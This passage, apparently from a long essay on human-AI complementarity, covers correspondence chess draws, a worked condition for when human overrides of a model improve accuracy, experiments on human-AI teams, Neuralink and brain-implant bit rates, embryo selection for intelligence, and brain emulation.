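Most of the remaining wins have little to do with better play. In the 32nd final, 17 games were decisive, and the last-placed competitor lost 13 of them. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) describes a player, presumably the same one, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, often in satisfactory positions. Edwards won two games, one against this player and one when an opponent apparently entered the wrong move. The column identifies only one ordinary win, but by CCLA's count there could have been as many as three.

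ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion, during the event. The ten players awarded those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title.

A high draw rate doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well, as Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, believed. Two excellent human-engine teams would therefore draw, and so would two engines playing without people. In the forum discussion *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that the final had 17 copies of the engine Stockfish playing one another. Another contributor, Uri Blass, guessed that the players sometimes choose moves Stockfish doesn't suggest, but check them with it first.

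One way to test whether players add anything to their engines would be to enter an unattended copy of Stockfish in a world correspondence chess final. In the 33rd final, it would have shared the title if its game with Dronov had been unfinished when he died and it had drawn all its other games. The organisers could also start games from unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship does to stop engines from drawing nearly every game. This would give a person who understood such positions better than the engine a chance to show it.

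### When overriding the machine helps

Cramton and Stephen's queen move at move 23 was an override, since they rejected what nearly every engine recommended. Whether overrides help on average depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of decisions it gets right. Let *r* be the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

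*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*

The first term on the right is what the machine achieves alone. The pair does better only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*, or *r*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

| Machine's accuracy | *r* must be more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × *w* |
| 70% | 2.3 × *w* |
| 90% | 9 × *w* |
| 95% | 19 × *w* |
| 99% | 99 × *w* |

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 contracts into those to renew and those to renegotiate, and a lawyer checks them all. She corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its right answers. If the model is 70 per cent accurate, she corrects 180 answers and spoils 35, which raises the number of right answers from 700 to 845. If it is 95 per cent accurate, she corrects only 30 and spoils 47 or 48, so the firm would do better to use the model's answers unchecked. The lawyer is equally skilled in both cases, but the second model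 makes only 50 mistakes for her to correct.

If a person always ignores the model, the pair is as accurate as she is, which is an improvement only when she is more accurate than the model. A person who is less accurate overall can still help, but she has to know which decisions she is good at and leave the rest to the model. If the model is 95 per cent accurate, a lawyer who corrects 60 per cent of its mistakes improves on it only if she spoils less than about 3 per cent of its right answers.

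The condition treats all mistakes as equally costly, and they often aren't. If each correction is worth *G* and each spoiled answer costs *L*, the pair gains when

(1 − *a*)*rG* > *awL*

If each error the lawyer corrects would have caused ten times the loss of each error she introduces, *r* needs to be only 1.9 times *w* at 95 per cent accuracy, and hers is 12 times. This is a good reason to have people check for rare, expensive errors instead of reviewing everything. The condition also leaves out the cost of her time, which can cancel the benefit, as it can when developers review code they didn't write.

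The numbers are much less favourable to people in chess. Suppose a modern engine throws away a win or a draw once in every 1,000 moves. A player who overrode it on her own judgement would have to be 999 times as likely to correct one of its mistakes as to spoil one of its good moves, just to match its results. Many of her changes would make no difference, because several moves often keep the draw.

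Edwards's bishop move suggests a way round this. He proposed an idea and let the engine search far enough along that line to confirm it, rather than overruling the engine at the last moment. When a machine checks the person's suggestions, a bad one uses some computing time but rarely becomes a bad decision, so *w* falls. The check will also reject some good suggestions, which lowers *r*. If the lawyer's *r* dropped from 60 to 30 per cent and her *w* from 5 to 0.5 per cent, she would correct 15 contracts and spoil about 5, a small gain, whereas before she had made things worse.

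This works only where confirming a good idea is easier than finding it, as it was with the bishop move. That is less likely with the engines Edwards described in 2023, which seldom miss an idea that a person can find.

### The experiments outside chess

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but somewhat worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. So a manager who knew that the AI was more accurate than her staff would usually have got better results by using it alone.

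Results varied around the average. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower its performance, as expected from the override condition. Pairs also tended to lose on decision tasks, such as judging whether a review is fake, but results were significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

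A single bad suggestion does less harm to someone writing a proposal than to someone choosing between two answers. The writer can keep one of the machine's paragraphs, discard another and ask for a third, while the person choosing can only accept the machine's answer or replace it. But few of the 106 experiments involved creative tasks, and most used AI from before 2023. Participants were often not specialists and had little time to learn when to trust the system, whereas Cramton and Stephen had studied their engines for far longer.

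Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly qualifies the result rather than overturning it. In METR's second trial, experienced developers were probably faster with AI, but the trial compared them only with developers who worked without it. It therefore shows that AI can help people, but not whether people help AI. The 2025 university security test is closer to the second question. Hints from the researchers led ARTEMIS to weaknesses it had missed by itself. This was a favourable case because the researchers already knew the weaknesses existed, but it shows that a person can add to an agent's results by telling it where to look, without editing its answers.

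Jarred Sumner did something similar when he translated Bun, by correcting the agents' instructions instead of their code. An override corrects one answer, while a change to the instructions can prevent a mistake in a thousand files, or introduce one if the new instruction is bad.

By contrast, the champion debaters gained little from coaching against the AI that had beaten them, and they had to argue without it afterwards. The experiment didn't include debaters who wrote their messages with the AI's help, which is the comparison a campaign manager would want.

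Some researchers think the usual design of AI tools makes partnership harder. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) objects to systems that give a recommendation and then defend it, because people may accept it without thinking or reject it without good reason. He prefers tools that help people test their own hypotheses, for example by gathering evidence for and against each option, and leave the conclusion to them. In terms of the override condition, such a tool should raise *r* and lower *w*. Koon offers principles but doesn't test them in an experiment, and he notes that people tend not to engage with the explanations AI systems already provide.

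### Deciding what is worth doing

Chess may also be a misleading guide to other work because its rules fix the goal, so players never have to decide what to aim for. A lawyer drafting an agreement has to know whether her client would rather lose a week or annoy a supplier, and the client may not know until someone asks. Nobody can measure the draft's accuracy until that question is settled.

Genewein and colleagues say one could call a system superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, people would no longer add anything to the system's general intelligence. Correspondence chess may already be close to that point for choosing moves, though its players are helping a chess engine rather than a general system.

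They decided not to use the definition. It would be harder to meet than their own, perhaps much harder, since people with powerful AI tools might keep adding something for a long time. They also think it encourages the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete once they could add no cognitive work to such a system. People would still be needed to use the system to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile.

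Engines choose better moves than people do, but people judged that endless draws were a problem. Edwards reports that at its 2023 congress the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) considered a new tie-break rule that might make play more competitive. An engine can calculate the best move under either rule, but which rule makes the better contest depends on what players and spectators enjoy.

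This reply is right about goals, but it applies to fewer people than it seems to. If a good agreement depends on what the client wants, an AI system can ask the client directly, so the client is still needed but the lawyer may not be. Stating a goal also takes much less time than carrying it out, so one person could direct the work that now occupies fifty. And people are not always good at choosing goals. The company that told its engineers to double their pull requests chose a number that is easy to count but is a poor measure of whether customers are better off.

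Koon worries about what happens when people lose sight of the choice of goal. Once an AI system beats people on one narrow measure, an organisation may use the result to justify handing over more of the decision, including considerations the measure left out. Nobody may notice if those considerations are neglected, because nobody is measuring them. For instance, a support centre that judges its AI by how quickly it closes calls could find that the AI beats every member of staff, while callers who gave up in frustration are recorded as calls closed quickly.

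## Brain implants as a faster connection to computers

People who use AI at work have to type or speak their instructions and read the answers on a screen. Elon Musk wants to replace this with a brain-computer interface, a device that reads or stimulates brain activity to exchange information with a computer. In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink to build one.

### Musk's bandwidth problem

Zheng and Meister quote Musk as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". Musk sees Neuralink's long-term purpose as giving the brain a connection fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". Licklider also wanted symbiosis, but he planned to achieve it by dividing the work between person and machine. Musk's version assumes that thoughts form much faster than anyone can type or say them, so a faster connection would let people communicate thoughts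 they already have.

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), Musk said he expected implants to reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. He said it would feel agonisingly slow if everyone spoke at a tenth of normal speed, and asked listeners to imagine communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than they do now. He accepted that the person at the other end would also need an implant, or they couldn't absorb the signals fast enough.

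A rate of 100 bits a second is 1,200 words a minute, by the formula that gave an expert typist 10 bits a second. The champion debaters in the persuasion experiments composed about 34 words a minute. A megabit a second would be 200,000 words a second, or roughly two novels. People could use such speeds only if they have far more to say than they can now express, or if the connection carried something other than words, such as a picture that the user imagines.

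Neuralink's current work is medical and more modest. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) counts 21 participants by January 2026, in trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. The trials recruit people with paralysis or severe speech loss and test their control of a computer, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company wants its speech trial, VOICE, to reach a conversational 140 words a minute. By December Neuralink was recruiting for a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company bases its application to sell a device on. The American regulator, the FDA, had approved the trial but not the implant.

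Its rivals differ mainly in how they reach the neurons. Paradromics also makes an implant with electrodes, while Meta is trying to decode typing from brain activity measured outside the skull. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

### From neurons to a cursor or a sentence

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first implant in January 2024. Vance, in *The Merge*, an article for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a disc of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The signals then go through several stages:

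1. The person tries to move a hand or to speak, and the electrodes pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons.
2. Software separates the spikes from the noise and counts how many arrive in each fraction of a second.
3. A decoder, which is a statistical model, converts the counts into a cursor movement, a letter or a speech sound.
4. If the output is text, a language model works out which words the person most probably meant.
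5. The person looks at the result and accepts or corrects it.

A simple decoder gives each neuron a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two neurons each fire 20 times a second at rest. When Arbaugh tries to move right, neuron A speeds up to 30 and neuron B slows to 15. With weights of 0.5 and −0.4, the cursor's speed to the right is

0.5 × (30 − 20) − 0.4 × (15 − 20) = 7 centimetres a second

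Engineers find the weights through calibration. They ask the user to attempt known movements, such as following a dot, and fit the weights to the recorded spikes. Real decoders use far more neurons and usually a neural network, but they learn from examples in the same way.

The language model's job is to combine two probabilities:

P(words | signals) ∝ P(signals | words) × P(words)

Suppose a user has written "a cup of", and the decoder gives "pea" a weight of 0.5 as the next word and "tea" 0.4. If the language model gives "pea" a probability of 0.001 and "tea" 0.3, the products are 0.0005 and 0.12, so "tea" appears on the screen. Such corrections are nearly always what the user wants, but someone who meant an unusual word has to notice the change and put the word back.

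Users also need a way to control when the implant decodes their speech. Until recently, people in Neuralink's speech trial pressed a button to start and stop the decoding. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype that detects the intention to speak from brain activity. One participant used it to telephone his wife in a synthetic voice and to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that can operate a computer. He starts the agent by imagining saying "Hey Neuralink", according to РБК-Україна's *Управління iPhone силою думки* (2026). Neuralink has tried these features with only one participant and has published no figures for their speed or accuracy.

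The signals don't stay the same for long. *Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces* (Salahuddin and Gao, 2021) explains that the brain reacts to an electrode as an injury. Immune cells cover it within a day, other cells build a scar around it over two or three weeks, and the inflammation can continue for months. Threads can also work loose, as some of Arbaugh's did. Musk put the share of Arbaugh's electrodes that work at only 10 to 15 per cent, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that after it changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

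A decoder fitted to last month's signals therefore gets worse, and the user has to calibrate it again. In *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, Łysoń (2026) describes how Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity, most of it unlabelled. The company says that with this model, some decoders work for weeks, and some users need ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

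### Text and speech

In 2021 researchers decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters a minute. Stanford's 2023 *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes a speech implant for a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys muscle control. The table compares these speeds with newer results and with ordinary typing and speech, converting all of them at five characters a word and one bit a character.

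| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing implant, BrainGate group (2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with Neuralink's implant (2026) | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Average volunteer at a keyboard | 51 | 4.3 |
| Stanford speech implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13.3 |

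The typing implant was only a fifth faster than the handwriting implant, but it was accurate and easy to set up. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster of its two users got 1.6 per cent of words wrong, about the same as in able-bodied typing. Both used it where they lived, and 30 sentences were enough to calibrate it. Reliability has improved at least as much as speed. In *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, Constantin (2026) describes a man who works full time and used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present.

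These are remarkable results for people who could barely communicate before. But for a healthy office worker, every implant in the table would be slower than speaking, including the one Neuralink hopes to build.

### The cursor record

Implants do better at controlling a cursor. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second and said this was better than most able-bodied people manage with a mouse.

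| Device | Type | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sensor headset, with blinks for clicks | external | 0.12 |
| Brainfingers headband | external | 0.35 to 0.43 |
| Headset that detects responses to visual signals | external | 0.82 |
| Three implant users (2017) | implant | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 |
| Arbaugh, March 2024 | implant | 4.61 |
| Neuralink's record, October 2026 | implant | 11.32 |
| Mouse, in a Greek laboratory test | hand | 5.2 to 6.0 |
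| Mouse, average given by Neuralink | hand | 8 to 10 |

The two mouse figures differ partly because they come from different tests. The lower one is from Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, who used a standard method based on the distance to a target, *d*, and its width, *w*. One movement counts as

log₂(*d*/*w* + 1) bits

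Hitting a target 1 centimetre wide and 15 centimetres away counts as log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so a person who does it in 0.7 seconds scores 5.7 bits a second. The method then adjusts the width for the scatter of the person's clicks, so careless clicking lowers the score.

Neuralink uses a game in which the user clicks whichever square of a grid lights up. With *N* squares, *c* correct clicks and *e* wrong ones in *t* seconds, the usual score is

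log₂(*N* − 1) × (*c* − *e*) / *t*

On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, 70 correct clicks and one wrong one in a minute would score about 11.3 bits a second, almost exactly the record. Each click counts for 9.8 bits here but would count for about 4 by the Greek laboratory's method, because the next square is on average only about 16 squares away. Neuralink's record therefore can't be compared with the lower mouse figure. It can be compared with the 8 to 10 bits a second that Neuralink gives for the mouse, which puts the best implant user a little ahead of an average person's hand. Both numbers are the company's own. Łysoń warns that results from different laboratories aren't directly comparable.

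The external devices are much slower because the skull and scalp blur and weaken the signals. Pino and colleagues tested 48 people without disabilities and found that a mouse was 12 to 17 times as fast as a headband with six sensors on the forehead. The volunteers always used the mouse first and had only about an hour's training with the headband, but the gap is too big for inexperience to explain. The headband also doesn't rely much on the brain. Users click by clenching their jaw, move the pointer up and down by tensing or relaxing their forehead, and move it sideways by glancing left or right.

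Meta used a scanner that detects the brain's magnetic fields to record nine volunteers as they typed about 22,000 sentences in total. The aim is to find a way to help people who cannot communicate that doesn't require surgery. The volunteers produced words only as fast as they could type, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading words from the brain could be faster than typing.

### The prediction of ten bits

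Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through an implant. They write that he could just as well use a telephone, because engineers designed it to match human speech, which already matches the speed of thought.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the name "the Musk illusion" for the belief behind Neuralink, that the mind is full of finished thoughts waiting to get out. In the next second a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things, and because each is available, she feels as if she could do them all, though she does them one after another. On this account, a faster connection to a computer would let her communicate very little more.

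They also conclude that patients can exchange information with computers without surgery, because a person needs only a few bits a second in either direction, and those can travel through the ears and mouth. Most paralysed people can hear and speak, so a voice command such as "Siri: sip beer" could direct a robot that works out the movements itself. After decades of implants meant to feed camera images into blind people's eyes, every recipient is still legally blind, whereas a computer can describe the scene aloud.

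The record of 11.32 bits a second fits the prediction well, but it probably would have even if the prediction were wrong. The grid game shows the user which square to click, and she selects it by intending to move a cursor, so a good implant should do about as well as a good mouse. The pace of improvement is slightly better evidence. The best result rose from 3.7 bits a second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026, a threefold gain in nine years. Reaching Musk's 100 bits a second would take a further ninefold gain, and reaching his megabit a second would take a gain of nearly 90,000-fold.

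### Capacity, decodable signals and expression

Jiang explains how an interface can improve greatly while its user speeds up only a little. People use "bandwidth" for three different quantities. Interface capacity is how much electrical activity the device can record. Decodable signals are the distinct brain states that software can recognise in the recording. Expression is what the person selects, confirms and is willing to have attributed to her.

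Neuralink's 2021 chip reads 1,024 electrodes. If it samples each one 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample, it records about 200 million bits a second, 18 million times the cursor record. Most of that is noise or repeats what other electrodes have picked up. The decodable part falls between these two rates. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports more than 200 bits a second from the company's implant with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 with a delay of 11. That is far more than any user has expressed, but the benchmark measures how much information the device collected, which can include information that nobody chose to send.

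In Jiang's example, a speech implant that reaches deeper into the brain's language areas may pick up words the person is preparing to say, but also words she is reading silently, imagining or deliberately holding back. A lawyer who reads an insulting email may think of a rude reply before a polite one. An implant that sent both would have a higher bit rate, but the rude reply would lose her the client. She has to choose which reply to send, and adding electrodes can't eliminate the time that takes.

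The champion debaters show roughly how gains would flatten. A debater who types at the average speed spends about 31 of the 95 seconds per reply on reading and thinking, and the rest on typing. Suppose an implant put her words on the screen instantly and she then needed 14 seconds to read them back before sending:

31 + 14 = 45 seconds

She would be about twice as fast. An expert typist would need 68 seconds to read and think and 14 to type, or 82 in total, so an implant would save only about a sixth of the time. Even a perfect implant can't improve on these figures, because they already assume that typing takes no time.

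Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves, save physical effort and decode more accurately, and smaller gains after that. This is a prediction, and he offers no measured curve to support it. He adds that better recording is still useful even if the final output is only tens of bits a second, because a weak signal is easier to find in a richer recording.

### Writing a skill into the brain

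All the rates in the tables are for output. Keeping up with AI also means taking in what it produces, and a lawyer who can dictate silently to an agent still reads its summaries at 233 words a minute. The more ambitious vision for implants also includes input, through electrodes that would write knowledge and skills into the brain.

Jiang argues that copying brain activity can't transfer physical skills because they aren't stored in one place. Copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would help only if it suited the beginner's hands, muscle control, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes. A cyclist learns to balance by wobbling, feeling the wobble and correcting it, and in the process her eyes, inner ear, muscles and brain adjust to one another. Stimulation might speed up this practice by giving better feedback, but couldn't replace it.

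We can conclude little from that about work in text and code, because Jiang deliberately leaves out facts and abstract concepts, which are what a lawyer would most like to upload. Hinton's point that no two brains are wired alike is more relevant to such work, since it means nobody knows what pattern of connections an implant would have to write for a given fact. This is a strong reason to doubt that uploading is close, though not proof that it is impossible.

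### What remains of Musk's case

Nobody has directly measured how fast thoughts form. Nearly all the evidence for 10 bits a second comes from people acting through their bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist behind those actions. The Rubik's cube and card-memory results are evidence that slow hands aren't the explanation, but those contestants were taking information in, which may not run at the same speed as forming a plan. Many people play podcasts faster than anyone talks, and at double speed, speech carries about 27 bits a second. So listeners can take in more than ordinary talking gives them, but nowhere near a thousand times more.

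Prediction can also let a person produce a longer message from fewer bits of input. Suppose a client asks whether a delivery can move to Friday. The lawyer answers "yes, if they pay for storage", and an AI system turns this into a courteous 150-word email. Her six words carry about 30 bits, and the email carries 750 by the same formula. The system needs information about the case, but the lawyer doesn't need a faster brain or an implant. She can type the six words in 7 seconds or say them in about 2, and if she wants to check the email, she then spends nearly 40 seconds reading it. The participant who commands Grok from his implant gets most of his extra power from Grok, which anyone with a microphone can also use.

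An implant that produces 140 words a minute is a great help to someone who can't speak. For healthy people, an implant might allow silent dictation on a train, or save a few hundredths of a second in a game by sending a command before the muscles move. It would also leave the hands free. But these gains wouldn't let people keep up with a language model that writes 60 words a second and runs in a thousand copies, and most people wouldn't have brain surgery just to dictate silently.

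### An experiment on people who can still speak

Healthy volunteers would provide the best test, but regulators are unlikely to allow surgery on them just to increase typing speed. Some trial participants come close. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that the faster user of the BrainGate implant has a spinal injury and can still talk. Researchers could compare such a person's implant with her own voice instead of someone else's.

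The researchers would need a task that makes her decide something, unlike the grid game. She might answer questions in her own words, or sort documents she has never seen into many categories with known right answers. She would speak in some sessions and use the implant in others, with the same language model helping her in both. The researchers would count only correct answers that she had confirmed, and give her months to practise. In some sessions they would also switch off a random half of the electrodes.

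If she were slower with the implant than with her voice, the device might still just be poor. The result would become decisive once turning off half the electrodes made no difference to her speed, because the device would then no longer be what limited her. Zheng and Meister predict that she would by then be about as fast as when she talks, while Musk predicts that she would be many times faster. A confirmed rate well above 50 bits a second, the top of the range for the activities Zheng and Meister surveyed, would show that Musk was right about the bottleneck, even if a megabit a second remained out of reach.

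## Genetic selection and brain emulation

Implants change how people communicate with computers, while other proposals would change the mind itself, through genes or drugs, or by running a copy of a brain as software. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises the chapter in which he compares these routes. Bostrom expected modest gains from better nutrition and little from drugs. He thought genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

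Bostrom still considered AI the most likely route to superintelligence. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of his book, reports that he saw "enormous" advantages for machines over biological minds, because engineers can copy them, edit them and add memory or processors. The review also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that machines and people may both face a wall of complexity that more computing power can't overcome. If Bengio is right, genetic enhancement would face the same limit. People and machines might then differ mainly in speed and quick access to knowledge, and better genes would do little to change either.

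### The best of ten embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and clinics already test embryos for some inherited diseases. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. The average IQ is 100, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. The expected gain is

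G = E(*n*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation in IQ that genes produce among one couple's embryos. E(*n*) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve is expected to be. For two draws it is 1/√π, or about 0.56.

Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 points for σ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, this was cautious, since estimates of the spread among siblings run from 7 to 11. The figure of 7.5 follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ, and if the embryos of one couple have half of the genetic variation found in the population:

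√(15² × ½ × ½) = 7.5

The best of ten embryos would then score about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5) above the average embryo. The blog post compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

That calculation assumes that the clinic can tell which embryo has the best genes. In practice it would use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. If the score explains a share *r*² of the variation in IQ across the population, the gain becomes

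G = E(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*²/2)

The newest score, from the company Herasight, may explain about 18 per cent, according to *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an article in the opinion magazine Aporia.

| Embryos | E(*n*) | Gain with perfect prediction | Gain with a score that explains 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
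| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only 63 per cent, and no ordinary IVF patient has a hundred. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the median at around five embryos. Some of those don't survive freezing or fail to implant, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. When Branwen modelled two real groups of patients using the genetic scores available in 2016, the gain fell to 0.39 IQ points in one group and 0.68 in the other. He thinks better scores will raise the gain, but never above about 7.5 points.

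Other estimates fall within the same narrow range. In 2019, geneticists using real scores expected an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points. They also found that in large families with up to 20 grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. *How to Make Superbabies*, an article in favour of the technology, puts the gain from a service sold by the company Heliospect at 3 to 7 points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, estimates a gain of at most about 6 points from ten embryos. That is less than the 8-point difference commonly seen when one person takes an IQ test twice.

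Even these figures may be too high, because a score can predict differences between strangers well and differences between siblings less well. For example, if parents with certain variants also read more to their children, those variants would predict IQ in the population partly because of the reading, which siblings share. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers therefore need to check each score on pairs of siblings. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that a score may lose accuracy if the environment changes before the child grows up, and that selecting for one trait can shift another.

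Newer medical evidence supports this. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026), a study of scores for breast cancer risk, found that sibling embryos usually differed only modestly. It advises against using such scores alone to choose embryos.

Embryo selection would not relieve any of the three constraints. A lawyer with seven more IQ points might notice a bad clause she would otherwise have missed, but she would not read or type any faster.

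### Twenty years to grow up

An embryo selected at the end of 2026 becomes a baby in 2027. One reader of *New cause area*, a March 2026 post that argues for funding intelligence enhancement, objects that such a child would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, which means 2047 at the earliest. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, arrives within 15 years, the child will still be at school. According to the reader, the author answers that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still usefully reduce the risk from AI if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. The child would then have between 14 and 29 years of work before AGI arrived.

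The answer holds if AI progress is slow, but progress in 2026 gave little reason to expect that. Between March and September, less time than a pregnancy takes, the best score on ARC Prize's games rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent on the same harness.

Drugs would work immediately and on adults. Controlled trials of stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy adults have mostly found small gains on some mental tests and none on others. *SRG 4* also notes that quite a few drugs once looked promising but then received little further study. One possible reason is publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

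An evolutionary argument that enthusiasts call Algernon's law also gives reason to expect little improvement. If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without a drawback, it would probably have evolved already. The argument has exceptions. For example, a brain that used more energy would have endangered people who often went hungry, but would hardly trouble an office worker. A stimulant can ease one limit of having a body by keeping the support worker alert late in the afternoon, but she still answers one caller at a time.

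### The case for much larger gains

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, agrees that most methods are too weak, and briefly dismisses drugs, brain training and brain-computer interfaces. He believes that AGI will destroy most of the future's value unless people first solve philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in mental ability to solve these problems, rather than to help people keep up with software at work. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has.

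Choosing the best of ten embryos with the 18 per cent score adds less than half a standard deviation. To get much further, Shulman and Bostrom considered iterated embryo selection, which would repeat the choice many times before any child is born:

1. Clinicians test a number of embryos and pick the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
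3. They combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the gains are large.

Benson-Tilsen's own estimate shows how far repeated selection might go. If a score explains 12 per cent of the variation in intelligence, raising it by one standard deviation raises intelligence by √0.12, or about a third, of a standard deviation. Raising the score by ten standard deviations would therefore add about 3.3 standard deviations of intelligence, or 50 IQ points. Picking the best of ten siblings raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations per round, so this would take at least nine rounds, and more if the useful variation ran out along the way. Even then, the child of average parents would be less than halfway to Benson-Tilsen's goal.

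Nobody can yet carry out the second step. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry, identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Benson-Tilsen prefers other ways of producing a cell with the desired genes, but accepts that they all face one unsolved problem. A cell's DNA carries chemical marks that help control which genes are active, and biologists don't fully know how to give a laboratory-made cell the marks it needs to grow into a healthy baby. The child also can't consent, although Benson-Tilsen thinks the same methods could make her unusually healthy.

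The other main objection is that genetic methods may take too long. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview who spent several years researching enhancement before moving to AI safety thinks genetic engineering could achieve a lot but doubts there is time for even one generation. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a post on which enhancement projects to fund, favours genetic methods but says they help only future children and are harder to improve by trial and error.

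It is also unclear whether much cleverer people would make AI safer. *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of work by Shulman and Bostrom, suggests that they might be wiser about AI or might build it sooner. Building powerful AI is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe, so having more talented researchers could speed up development more than safety work.

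The results of people who are already exceptional suggest where enhancement would help. The champion debaters lost to an AI that wrote far more than they could, but the best professional in the university security test beat every agent, largely by following up discoveries. Strong enhancement should therefore help most in work like the security test. It would reduce translation overhead a little, because people who work out what they want faster can state it sooner, but it would not change embodiment or the interface.

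### Running a brain on a computer

Whole brain emulation would get rid of the body. Researchers would record and map a brain in detail, then build a computer model that works in the same way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

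Emulating a brain requires recordings of the neurons' activity in a living brain, a map of how the neurons connect, and a model that combines the two. Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete maps of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first map, of a tiny worm, to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the nearly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would cost almost $10 trillion. The real cost could be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complex and people have to correct many of the software's tracing errors. It could also be lower if methods keep improving.

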